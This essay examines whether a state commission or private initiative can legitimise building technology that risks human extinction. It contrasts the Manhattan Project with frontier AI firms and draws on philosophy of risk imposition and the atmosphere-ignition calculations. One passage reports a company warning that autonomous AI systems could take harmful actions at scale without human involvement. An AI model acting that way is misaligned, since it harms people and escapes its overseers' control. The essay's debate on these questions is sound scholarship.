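# State commission and private initiative as sources of legitimacy for building dangerous technology

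## The question and the two cases behind it

Anyone who builds a dangerous technology exposes other people to a risk they did not choose. Usually the potential harm is small or local. But a few technologies could kill much or all of humanity, and then it matters who has the right to build them. People have proposed four sources for that right: the builder's own judgment that the risk is worth taking, an order from an elected government, the absence of a law forbidding the work, and a licence from a public body that can withdraw it.

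Two cases have shaped the debate. The United States government built the atomic bomb in wartime, on its president's orders. A handful of companies are building frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of the day, because their founders decided to.

In August 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner drafted a letter, which Albert Einstein signed, to President Franklin Roosevelt about the possibility that Nazi Germany would develop nuclear weapons. The Army Corps of Engineers took over the American effort in 1942 as the Manhattan Project, and General Leslie Groves directed it until 1946. The government paid nearly $2 billion ($28 billion to $37 billion in 2025 money, depending on the conversion), over nine tenths of it for factories and fissile material. Nearly 130,000 people worked on the project at its peak. Its founders feared a German bomb. *Why would anyone build it?* (Tallarita,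 2026) quotes a 1940 memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Birmingham, who thought the weapon might be unsuitable for Britain to use because it would kill so many civilians, but still saw a matching counter-threat as the best reply to a German threat. Some physicists also worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the possibility and found it very unlikely, though their report ended with a call for more work on the subject, as Häggström notes in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). The United States exploded a test device in July 1945, two months after Germany's surrender, and dropped two bombs on Japan in August.

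Former employees of OpenAI, another AI company, founded Anthropic in 2021 without a government order. In a letter to prospective shareholders, quoted by Ortutay in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026), they say they did so in large part to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the money raised from private investors at $141 billion, nearly four times the cost of the whole Manhattan Project even on the higher conversion. He expects the founders to keep control of the company indefinitely through a special class of share. In its S-1, the document an American company must file before it first sells shares to the public, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The filing was published on 26 October 2026. Nolan (2026),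 in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

The atomic bomb is the standard example of a state commission, meaning a government order to build something with public money and under public direction. Frontier AI came from private initiative, meaning that people who held no public office decided to build it without being ordered to. The two terms differ in where the decision comes from, not in who does the work. A private firm that makes parts for a government weapon works on commission. An AI company that later sells to a ministry or obeys a regulator still began on its own initiative. Neither term is a moral judgment. Dictators commission things too, and whether Roosevelt's secret order amounted to a mandate from the American public is disputed.

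### Legitimacy, justification and legality

Suppose a patient will die without an operation, understands this, and refuses. The surgeon waits until the patient is under anaesthetic for something minor and operates anyway. The operation goes well, and the patient lives another thirty years. Any competent colleague would have recommended the operation, but the decision was the patient's to make. The operation had a justification, meaning good reasons that hold whoever acts on them, but it lacked legitimacy, which is the right to make a decision for somebody else.

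A surgeon can also have a patient's authority to operate but poor reasons for doing so, as when the patient agrees, freely and with full information, to an operation that a careful surgeon would advise against.

Legality is also a separate matter. A surgeon who operates on a competent adult who has refused wrongs the patient and, in most countries, breaks the law. In a country whose statutes let doctors overrule their patients, the same operation would be lawful, but the patient would have no less of a claim to decide.

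The philosopher A. John Simmons worked out this distinction for states in *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999). He treats justifying the state as a reply to the anarchist, which requires showing that some realisable kind of state is morally acceptable and better than having no state. Whether a particular state has the right to rule particular people depends instead on the actual history of its dealings with them. On John Locke's view, which Simmons defends, it depends on whether they consented. If an army imposed a modest, well-run state on a population by force, that state would be of a justifiable kind, but it would have no more right to enforce justice than a group of its own subjects has.

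Simmons also separates legitimacy from lawfulness and approval, which people often treat as part of it. Coming to power and governing by the accepted rules counts in a regime's favour, but it does not create the relation with its subjects that would give it a right to rule them. Social scientists since Max Weber have mostly measured a regime's legitimacy by whether its subjects believe in it, and Simmons objects that a government could then produce its own legitimacy by indoctrination. Likewise, being well liked does not authorise a company to take risks with other people's lives.

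Simmons's account of states does not apply perfectly to builders, though. For Simmons, a legitimate state has a right to obedience, and no AI company claims that the public owes it obedience. A builder needs a narrower right, to make one decision whose consequences fall on others. Some philosophers use "legitimacy" in a weaker sense, to mean a permission to coerce that gives nobody else a duty to comply, and Simmons observes that this sharply narrows the gap between legitimacy and justification. If critics of the AI companies hold that a builder needs more than good reasons, they have to explain where the extra requirement comes from, because they cannot derive it from a duty to obey.

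In *Justice and Legitimacy in Contemporary Liberal Thought*, Sleat (2015) disagrees with a view he attributes to many liberal philosophers, that to call a state legitimate is only to call it sufficiently just. Applied to technology, this view would make the right to proceed depend on how good and how fair the project is. Who made the decision would matter only to the extent that it made the project more or less fair.

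The distinction has already appeared in arguments about AI companies. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) criticizes Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, a document that places the company above operators and users in the order of authority. The paper grants that the constitution is thoughtful and that publishing it makes the company more transparent, but objects that "seriousness is not a substitute for legitimacy". Like the patient's complaint against the surgeon, this objection would stand even if the work were done better.

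### The mandate thesis and the estimate thesis

A surgeon who operates after the patient has refused acts wrongly, even with good reasons. Good reasons are therefore not always enough for moral permission, which is whatever makes it not wrong to impose a given risk. The dispute about the bomb and AI is about where that permission comes from when the risk is catastrophic.

One answer is a democratic mandate, meaning authority to act that comes from the people through a procedure they can inform, contest and reverse. The weak form of the mandate thesis is that imposing a catastrophic risk is permissible only with such a mandate. The strong form adds that the mandate is sufficient. The rival answer, the estimate thesis, is that a builder may impose the risk if it reasonably judges that building is better than not building.

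The three positions give different verdicts on the same builder:

| The builder has | Weak mandate thesis | Strong mandate thesis | Estimate thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| a reasonable estimate but no mandate | wrong | wrong | permissible |
| a mandate but no reasonable estimate | undecided | permissible | no permission from this source |
| both | undecided | permissible | permissible |
| neither | wrong | wrong | no permission from this source |

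The AI companies belong in the top row if their estimates are reasonable, and in that row the estimate thesis conflicts with both forms of the mandate thesis. The weak and strong forms of the mandate thesis differ in the second row. If an electorate votes, after a full debate, for a project that its own engineers think will probably kill everyone, someone who holds the strong form has to call the project permissible, while someone who holds the weak form can still deny that it is.

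Locke's account of consent, as Simmons reads it, has the structure of the weak form. Consent is necessary before a state may rule anyone, but it is not sufficient, because people cannot bind themselves by consent to an immoral arrangement. Häggström, a mathematician, takes a similar view of AI. He thinks it wrong for the leading companies to proceed without "democratically legitimate collective consent", which he believes would require election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who understood it. Even with that consent, he wants developers to demonstrate before release that the risk is small.

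A statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has the same two-part structure. Its tens of thousands of signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The scientific condition concerns justification. The public condition is closer to legitimacy, but it doesn't amount to a mandate, because a mandate requires a procedure and buy-in is only an attitude. If Simmons is right about Weber, a company could meet the public condition with an effective enough advertising campaign.

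The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has offered the kind of figure a builder would need to act on the estimate thesis. Häggström reports that Aaronson would not halt AI development over a probability of extinction below 2%, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Much ordinary practice supports the estimate thesis. Drivers put pedestrians at risk on their own judgment, and nobody thinks each trip needs a vote. Delay also leads to deaths if the technology would have saved lives, and a government can be a worse judge of the risk than the people who do the work. Supporters of the mandate thesis tend to start from how much is at stake. A driver's mistake may kill a few people, but a builder who misjudges a catastrophic risk could leave nobody alive to correct the mistake.

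### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are common in American policy. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, collects several. In 2024, a commission that reports to Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI, and a few months later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks such analogies are misdirecting policy. A nuclear launch could kill multitudes within half an hour, whereas in Gibbons's account AI causes harm after a company deploys a model and malicious people use it. Gibbons adds that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to the public release of a capability that anyone can use and improve. But the companies also fear harm that this account leaves out. Anthropic warned investors, Nolan reports, that increasingly autonomous systems could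 take harmful actions at scale with no human involved.

Other writers point to further differences between nuclear technology and AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects the nuclear model for AI policy because nuclear technology is a narrow field, while AI has uses across the economy. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that intelligence agencies can detect reactors, fuel and centrifuges crossing borders, but that almost nothing can stop an AI model from spreading once its developer has released it openly. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, argues that nuclear winter, the slow aftermath of a nuclear war, is a better parallel for AI than the sudden blast.

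Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record and concluded that the comparison can be useful even if the two technologies are not closely similar. It supplies concepts, shows which policies would fail for AI and why, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The comparison also seems useful for questions of authority, because most of the differences affect policy tools, such as whether inspectors could find a hidden project or whether an export ban would work, and not who may decide to build. One exception is that an openly released model may be impossible to recall. If so, the public can stop it only before release, and a mandate given afterwards would be worth very little.

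The difference in purpose is more serious. The Manhattan Project built a bomb to be used as a weapon, while AI companies sell a product, and large-scale deaths from it would be a failure. This changes the justification, because the benefits to be weighed against the danger are of a different kind. It also seems to strengthen the companies' claim to legitimacy. States reserve nuclear weapons for themselves, but carmakers and chemical companies don't wait for a vote before making their products, even though those products kill bystanders every year. A defender of private initiative can fairly ask why AI should be treated differently from these other products.

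Part of the reply is that commerce enjoys this freedom on the understanding that the harm stays limited and that somebody can pay for it. Anthropic told investors that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The other part is that customers who accept the terms of service consent only for themselves, while a neighbour who has never used the product faces the same risk of extinction. That danger raises the question of who may decide for the neighbour, whatever the technology is for. The bomb project raised the same question with the risk of igniting the atmosphere, an unwanted side risk that threatened Americans as much as their enemies and that somebody had to accept on everyone's behalf. A catastrophic failure of an AI system would be a risk of the same sort, so the comparison of authority is closest at the July 1945 test, before anyone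 had used the bomb on an enemy.

The economic historian Adam Tooze (2026) has a different objection to the comparison. In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, he finds it too comforting because private greed and financial engineering drive AI in a way that they never drove the bomb. He cites a colleague's remark that a decision to wind down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. If stopping AI would cause one, the public has less practical than formal power to reverse the decision to build it, and any mandate that depends on that power is weaker too.

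Gibbons does find one use for the analogy. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and each frontier AI company is also headed by one person, whose decision to release a model could eventually harm millions. Both arrangements make people uneasy. Members of Congress have introduced a bill to limit the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first, and polls find most Americans uncomfortable with leaving that choice to one person. A state commission can therefore put a decision in one person's hands, just as a company can. But voters can replace a president, while they have no vote on who runs Anthropic or OpenAI.

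## Imposing a risk on people who have not agreed to it

Throwing a brick from a high building at someone below is an attack. Throwing it without looking to see whether anyone is there is a different kind of wrong, even if the pavement turns out to be empty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) uses these two cases to show that risk imposition (exposing other people to a chance of harm they did not choose) needs its own moral analysis. Multiplying the wrongness of the attack by the probability of a hit does not explain what the careless thrower did wrong.

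Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* gives a more ordinary example. Beth drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices. Whether she harmed him is debatable, but on several plausible accounts she wronged him.

If she did, it seems natural to say that Adam has a right not to be put at risk. Yet sober drivers also raise his chance of dying, as do neighbours who burn coal or go to work with the flu. A right against every such risk would forbid nearly everything people do. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses this problem against people who oppose advanced AI because it might kill someone. Everyone risks other people's lives daily, Decker argues, so the possibility of killing someone cannot settle the argument by itself. Decker is right, but this shows only that some risks are permissible, not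 which ones.

An obvious answer is to set a threshold, so that a right against being killed covers large chances of death but not tiny ones. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick saw why believers in strict rights cannot easily do this. They hold that stealing even a pin violates its owner's rights, and if they accept no minimum size for a harm, it is hard to see how they could justify a minimum probability. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) grants that a small chance of a large harm need not count the same as a small harm, but still thinks that any limit would have to come from outside the theory of rights. *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) defends the right by considering whether a harm would be a normal result of the action as well as how probable it is. That may distinguish Beth from a careful driver, but it is less clear what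 would count as normal for a machine that nobody has built before.

### Adding up costs and benefits

Regulators and engineers often avoid the question of rights by judging a risk acceptable if the benefits to everyone outweigh the harms, each weighted by its probability. Driving easily meets this test, so the approach does not rule out everyday activities just because they put others at risk.

Hansson objects to judging risks by total expected harm, using the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory. The managers can send in the only available repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion, or they can vent the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if they vent the gas. Minimising expected deaths therefore requires sending him in, even though a reasonable manager might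 refuse to put nearly all the danger on one man. A total also doesn't show who gains. A polluting plant may benefit a country overall while the people living near the plant breathe all the fumes and receive a small share of the money.

Using expected totals for catastrophes has a further problem. If a seat-belt law cuts expected traffic deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about a hundred more people will survive each year, because chance evens out over many accidents. Hansson points out that chance cannot even out over an event like a nuclear war, however many other decisions people make by the same rule. A project with a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive has an expected toll of 80 million, but it will kill either nobody or everybody. Häggström would still give such figures very serious weight, but does not treat them as decisive, because decision theorists have not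 settled how to handle very small chances of enormous losses.

### Compensation

In Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), each person's rights form a boundary, and "voluntary consent opens the border for crossings". Nozick asks why someone willing to pay full compensation afterwards should need consent beforehand.

One objection to a rule of "cross and compensate" is that it gives the whole benefit of the exchange to the party that acts without asking. Suppose a company would pay up to $1,000 to do something to you, and you would agree to it for $200. If you bargained, you would settle somewhere in between. If the company may act first and pay later, it owes you only the $200 that leaves you no worse off, and keeps the whole $800 gain. A court could try to award the price the two of you would have agreed on, but Nozick thinks the best way to find that price is to let you negotiate.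 People also fear some acts even when they know they would be fully compensated, which he counts as a further reason to forbid those acts.

Nozick remarks briefly that a rule allowing any act so long as the injured party is compensated would in effect forbid injuries that no payment can make good, because nobody could meet that condition. By this reasoning, a builder who cannot compensate people for their deaths cannot rely on the rule. But applied strictly, the reasoning would also forbid driving, since no driver can compensate a dead pedestrian.

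Hayenhjelm (2018), in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, explores a narrower principle, under which it would be wrong to risk either the permanent loss of a whole kind of thing or damage that is repairable in principle but too great for anyone to realistically repair. Human extinction would plainly be the loss of a kind. A single traffic death doesn't seem to be, so the principle could permit driving.

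### What each person could reject

Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. In the best-known version, by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, each person may object only on their own behalf, so small benefits to many people can't be added up to outweigh one person's death. This protects the repairman. But much depends on whether people object before anyone knows how things will turn out (ex ante) or afterwards (ex post).

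The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism illustrates the difference between ex post and ex ante judgments with the example of Bob, who is killed by a faultless driver while walking his dog. Ex post, Bob has lost his life, while a ban on driving would have burdened anyone else much less. His objection is therefore the strongest, so driving is forbidden and the problem of paralysis returns. Ex ante, Bob faces a tiny chance of death and a near certainty of many benefits, so he has no reasonable objection.

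Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, sets out a similar case from Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they all receive one of two vaccines. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other protects 999 children in 1,000 completely but does not work for the rest, so about a thousand die. Most people would choose the second, and so would ex ante contractualists, because it gives each child better prospects. Ex post contractualists seem committed to the first, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one who lives with a paralysed leg.

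Ex ante contractualism also has awkward results. Suppose a state picks a few citizens by lot for painful and dangerous medical experiments. This might improve everyone's prospects, because each person would probably benefit from the research and would probably not be picked, but seizing the unlucky few still looks wrong. In another of Suikkanen's cases, which comes from Sophia Reibetanz Moreau, a mine is hidden in a field where a hundred labourers are about to work, and it will certainly injure one of them. You can remove it, but you will catch pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. Each labourer's complaint, discounted to 1%, is a tenth as strong as yours, so on this view you may leave the mine there. Korbinian Rüger argues in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that contractualists should return to the ex post view because of consequences like these.

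The encyclopedia's entry gives the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path. He wants nothing from air travel, and falling debris might kill him, so he can object even before anything happens. Contractualists may reply that Jeb, like everyone else, benefits from a general freedom to live by one's own values, and that this freedom has to include some activities that put others at slight risk.

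If a project has a 1% chance of killing everyone, a dying patient whom it might cure could have good reason, ex ante, to accept the risk, while a healthy person who wants nothing from it could have good reason to refuse. Each person also faces the same chance of death as in a lottery that kills one human in a hundred, so an ex ante contractualist will find it hard to explain why risking all of humanity is worse.

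Judging the risk ex post may not help much. With the vaccine, everyone knows that some children will die, though not which ones, while with the project probably nobody will. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* gives the complaints of people we know will exist priority over complaints that nobody may turn out to have. By that standard, the complaint of a person killed in an unlikely extinction seems to count for less than that of a person killed in traffic, which is odd because extinction is the larger danger.

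*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* suggests discounting complaints only by objective risk, not by the risk that comes from our ignorance. This would be hard to apply, as the atomic test of July 1945 shows. Igniting the atmosphere was physically impossible, so the objective risk was apparently zero, but the people who went ahead with the test could not be sure of that.

### Fair exchanges of risk

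Hansson begins with a presumption that nobody may put you at risk, and asks what could override it. A greater benefit to other people is not enough, because accepting that as a justification would permit exploitation. But requiring each risk to benefit the person who bears it would be too strict, since you gain nothing from a particular stranger's drive across town. You do gain from an arrangement that lets you and strangers drive near each other.

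Hansson allows people to exchange different kinds of risk. You may live beside a factory whose product you never use, while someone across the country lives beside the factory that makes yours. But the exchange must also be fair. Otherwise an upper class could leave all the dangerous work to a lower class that did only slightly better than it would outside society. The final version of the rule therefore requires a risk to be part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage", where "her" means the person at risk. Hansson calls this rule preliminary and leaves open how much equity it requires. Under it, whoever imposes a risk must justify exposing this particular person to it, rather than just show that the risk is acceptable in general.

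### Four conditions and three cases

Although these theories differ in many ways, together they suggest four things that usually make an imposed risk acceptable. The people at risk may have consented, or they may be sure of compensation if they are harmed. The risk may be reciprocal, meaning that they impose similar risks on others or share fairly in the benefits. Or they may be able to avoid the danger without excessive hardship.

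Scanlon gives an example of this last condition. A city must dig up hazardous waste near some houses, and a little will escape into the air. The officials put up barriers and warn everyone to stay indoors. A resident who climbs over to have a look has no claim against them, since they gave her a real chance to stay safe. Contractualists think the officials should issue warnings even if a secret removal would injure fewer people, because adults have reason to want some control over their own exposure.

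Few risks meet all four conditions, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weak showing on another.

A driver imposes a risk on pedestrians who have not agreed to the trip. The driver's insurer can compensate injured pedestrians fairly well, but if a pedestrian dies, it can compensate only the family. Endörfer, a contractualist, thinks compensation is likely to play an immensely important part in any compromise between banning such useful activities and simply allowing them. Few people can avoid the risk by keeping away from roads. The main justification for imposing it is reciprocity, because most people drive at some point, and those who never do still depend on ambulances and deliveries.

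When a chemical plant stands beside a town, some residents work there or moved in knowing about it, but their children had no say. The owner can pay for medical care or buy out households that want to move. A family with little money may find it hard to leave without a buyout. Reciprocity depends on whether the town gets a fair share of the plant's benefits in return for bearing its pollution.

Compensation offers limited protection here because some harms are hard to trace to their cause. Hansson imagines three chemicals, each of which gives cancer to an extra five people out of a thousand exposed. The first causes a liver cancer that hardly anyone gets otherwise, so the victims can prove their case. The second raises leukaemia from ten cases to fifteen, and nobody can tell which five the owner is responsible for. The third raises lung cancer from 100 cases to 105, an increase that researchers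 cannot distinguish from chance, so a company could cause those five deaths and never face a claim. Still, the town can sue over the harms it can trace, and it can press the owner or the government to close the plant. These options give the neighbours some bargaining power, though the plant may well be unacceptable anyway.

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks the passengers whether to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. To obtain consent in the same way, the builder of a technology with a 1% chance of killing everyone would have to ask eight billion people, many of them too young to answer. If only one in a million refused, there would be 8,000 refusals. Häggström, drawing on Hansson's work, notes that no large project could ever go ahead if each person had a veto, but that without one there is no informed consent.

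Compensation is impossible if a disaster kills everyone. A liability claim needs a survivor or an heir to bring it, a court to hear it and a defendant with money to pay, and none of these would exist. Insurance moves money from the many policyholders who escape a disaster to the few who don't, so it can't work when nobody escapes. A disaster that killed a million people might be too large for insurers to cover, but there would still be people to compensate.

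Liability normally also discourages recklessness, because a company that expects to pay for damage has reason to prevent it. No company expects to pay damages for extinction, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives it no reason to cut the risk from 10% to 1%. Its staff do have another reason to cut the risk, because they would die too, but that motive covers only themselves and the people they care about, and doesn't grow with the number of strangers at risk.

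If the average person would accept $10,000 for a 1% chance of death, paying everyone beforehand would cost the builder $80 trillion. That is more than 500 times what Anthropic has raised from private investors, and some people would refuse at any price. An AI company might answer that it will compensate people with cures and cheaper goods instead. This would be a serious offer if the benefits were large enough and reached everyone. But people who can't refuse it are in the position Nozick described, where the party that imposes the risk without asking also decides how much compensation they get.

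Reciprocity can justify the risks of driving because drivers can all grant each other the same permission and come out ahead, but it fails when the risk is extinction. If 69 builders each granted the others permission to run an independent 1% chance of extinction, humanity would have about an even chance of surviving. Häggström argues similarly that a company may find the risk of releasing one AI model tolerable, but that its rivals can reason the same way, and the risks of successive models add up. So only a few can have the permission, and the rest of humanity bears a risk that it could never impose in return. A builder could still appeal to Hansson's broader kind of exchange, in which people accept the danger in return for a fair share of the benefits. But extinction would end that exchange too, and whoever lost out could not be repaid later from someone else's risk-taking.

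Nobody can opt out of the risk of extinction. Scanlon's residents could act on a warning by shutting their windows. An investor who reads about extinction risk in a company's filing can decide not to buy the shares, but is still exposed to the risk.

### From individual consent to a collective decision

A project that fails all four conditions may still be justified. The city's officials were right to dig up the waste because leaving it in the ground was more dangerous, and a builder might likewise argue that a 1% risk is better than the alternative. If an asteroid were certain to hit the Earth, almost anyone would accept a 1% chance that the attempt to deflect it would kill everyone. But this kind of argument depends entirely on the comparison with doing nothing, and somebody has to decide whether that comparison is correct. In Scanlon's example, the city decides on behalf of its residents,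 rather than a waste company acting on its own initiative.

With most risks, people who disagree can make separate choices, as when one family moves away from a dangerous plant and another stays. A project that risks extinction endangers everyone, including those who refuse the risk. But if one objector can stop the project, that person also decides for everyone, including patients it might have saved. There can be only one decision, so people ask for a process that gives everyone a say. This is a large part of the appeal of a democratic mandate, and it is why Häggström, having found individual consent unworkable, asks for collective consent through elections.

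However, a collective decision can impose a risk on people who have not consented to it. Suppose two of the passengers in the taxi vote to jump the bridge and the third votes against it. She had a say, but she did not agree to the jump, and it may kill her. Anyone who thinks the vote justifies the jump needs a separate argument that a majority may risk the lives of people who refused.

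## Whether the builder's own risk estimate can justify going ahead

Häggström's taxi driver asked the passengers before jumping the bridge. Under the estimate thesis the driver need not ask, so long as the driver reasonably judges that jumping is better than stopping. Written out for a builder, the thesis has three premises:

1. If we build, the chance of a catastrophe is p.
2. Given p, and given what our rivals will do, building is better than not building.
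3. Anyone who reasonably judges that the first two premises are true may build.

The first premise is a forecast. The second compares it with a forecast of what will happen if the builder stays out, and adds a judgment about how much the benefits are worth. Only the third concerns permission. The surgeon who operated on the unwilling patient was right about the equivalents of the first two premises but did not have the patient's consent.

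Leaders of AI companies have publicly put numbers on the first premise. At a conference in March 2024, Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, put the chance that AI ends humanity at about 10% or 20%. He added that the probable good outcome outweighed the bad one, which is the second premise in brief. At an Axios event in September 2025, Amodei put the chance of things going really badly at 25%, the top of the range Nolan reported in October 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, declined to give a number in a July 2025 interview but thought the risk was above zero and probably not negligible. These answers are hard to compare, since things could go really badly and still leave most people alive. They are also judgments offered in conversation, with no calculation that an outsider could check, whereas the physicists who built the atomic bomb did have a calculation.

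### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the laboratory at Los Alamos, gathered a few theoretical physicists in Berkeley to work on the design of an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, pointed out that the explosion would heat the surrounding air to temperatures never before reached on Earth. Nitrogen nuclei might then fuse and release enough energy to heat the next layer of air, spreading the reaction around the planet. The hydrogen in seawater was a second worry. Ord (2022) observes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that a single test could have caused this disaster, without a war and before any public scrutiny of the project.

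Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to see his superior, Arthur Compton. CounterPunch's *Trinity Bomb Test* (2025), quoting another of Ord's books, gives Compton's condition that nobody must ever make the bombs without a "firm and reliable conclusion" that they could not explode the air or the sea. Compton also recalled thinking that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

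Meanwhile Hans Bethe, who later led the theory division at Los Alamos, had studied the problem. In a 1991 interview that Horgan transcribes in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and said that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed.

A reaction can spread through the air only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains that two fusing nitrogen nuclei can yield up to 17.7 million electronvolts, most usefully by breaking up into a magnesium nucleus and a fast alpha particle. These particles pass some of this energy to electrons, which give off X-rays when hot. Air is transparent to those X-rays, so the energy escapes instead of heating the next region. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller plotted the energy gains against the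 losses over a wide range of temperatures and found that the losses were always larger. They called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor.

Their report, numbered LA-602, is the fullest surviving version of the argument, but they wrote it in 1946, a year after the test. Bethe maintained that earlier work had already settled the matter. Even the later version had two weaknesses. The safety factor shrank as the temperature rose, and nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the report assumed that they fuse more readily than was thought realistic. Still, Wiescher and Langanke conclude that without measurements of the fusion rate, ignition "could not be deemed impossible" before the test. The report's abstract, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints, claims only that no self-propagating reaction "is likely to be started".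 In the early 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge made the measurements with an accelerator built for the purpose, and found that the nuclei fused less readily than the report had assumed.

A well-known number in this story may be worthless. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in a Sunday newspaper supplement. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023), Buck reported that Compton would let the project proceed only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. Horgan gives the figure from the same interview as slightly less than one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe rejected any such threshold. He wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and that ignition was simply impossible, not a matter of probabilities. The Nautilus article also casts doubt on the interview itself,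 because many of Compton's quotations in it repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word.

If Compton did apply the larger figure, it would have meant accepting about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of some 2.3 billion people. Probably no one at Los Alamos thought about it that way.

Accounts of Enrico Fermi, the project's leading experimentalist, also conflict. On the night of the test he offered to take bets on whether the explosion would burn up New Mexico or the whole world, which Bethe took as a joke to relieve the tension. Daniel Ellsberg, the former Pentagon analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, told The Real News Network that Fermi put the chance of disaster at about 10% because he feared the calculations had missed an unknown effect. The two versions are partly compatible, since Fermi could have trusted the arithmetic and still worried about what it left out. But it is hard to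 believe he would have stayed to watch if he sincerely expected a 10% chance of killing everyone.

### Who was told

Oppenheimer took the danger of ignition to Compton, an unelected physicist. No known record shows that anyone told Roosevelt, Truman or a member of Congress about it. In a second interview with The Real News Network, Ellsberg says that none of the scientists who foresaw the bomb's dangers acted to bring the public and Congress into the discussion. He was talking about the weapon in general, so his remark is only indirect evidence about ignition, and a spoken briefing could have left no record. Most likely, though, no elected official knew.

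Adolf Hitler knew that his scientists could not rule out a fission reaction that would never stop. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether such a reaction would certainly stop, and got no final answer. Speer's memoir describes Hitler as "plainly not delighted" that the earth under his rule might become a glowing star. Ellsberg believes this helped turn Hitler against the bomb, while Nautilus attributes the weak German effort to the scientists' doubts that they could finish in time to affect the war.

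Bethe would probably have seen no reason to brief the president on the risk of igniting the atmosphere, because he had calculated that it could not happen. He was right about the physics, but this defence uses the builders' own estimate to decide whether anyone else should examine that estimate. Ord objects to the conditions under which the scientists made it. Wartime secrecy ruled out external review, so a calculation on which everyone's life might depend got less outside scrutiny than an ordinary academic paper. The scientists also badly wanted their country to have the bomb. Ord suggests that the project could at least have appointed a "red team" to argue for stopping, and a second group to analyse the problem without seeing the first group's reasons. Even so, he doubts that one nation, let alone a handful of scientists, had the right to decide for humanity that the checking had been thorough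 enough.

So even in a project that the government had ordered, the builders themselves judged the risk of igniting the atmosphere. The third premise of the estimate thesis can therefore still hold fully inside a state-commissioned project. Someone who favours private initiative could reasonably point out that the president's order did nothing to protect the world in this instance. Any protection came from Teller's willingness to raise an alarm and Bethe's ability to answer it.

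### When the argument for safety is itself wrong

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a reader should not adopt this figure, because it is only the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

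The report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound, which here is one in a billion. If the argument looks very solid, it might have a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe given such a flaw might also be only one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million. The total risk is therefore about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report is wrong.

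More than one argument in a thousand is probably flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of retractions in biomedical research, which implies that between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

A risk estimate can be wrong because of a mistake in the arithmetic, in the model of the particular case or in the underlying theory. Lord Kelvin used sound methods to calculate that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, but the physics he relied on did not yet include radioactive heating. In the American Castle Bravo test of 1954, the mistake was in the model. Scientists at Los Alamos expected a yield of about five megatons and got fifteen, because they had assumed that one form of the lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. The fallout contaminated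 a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died.

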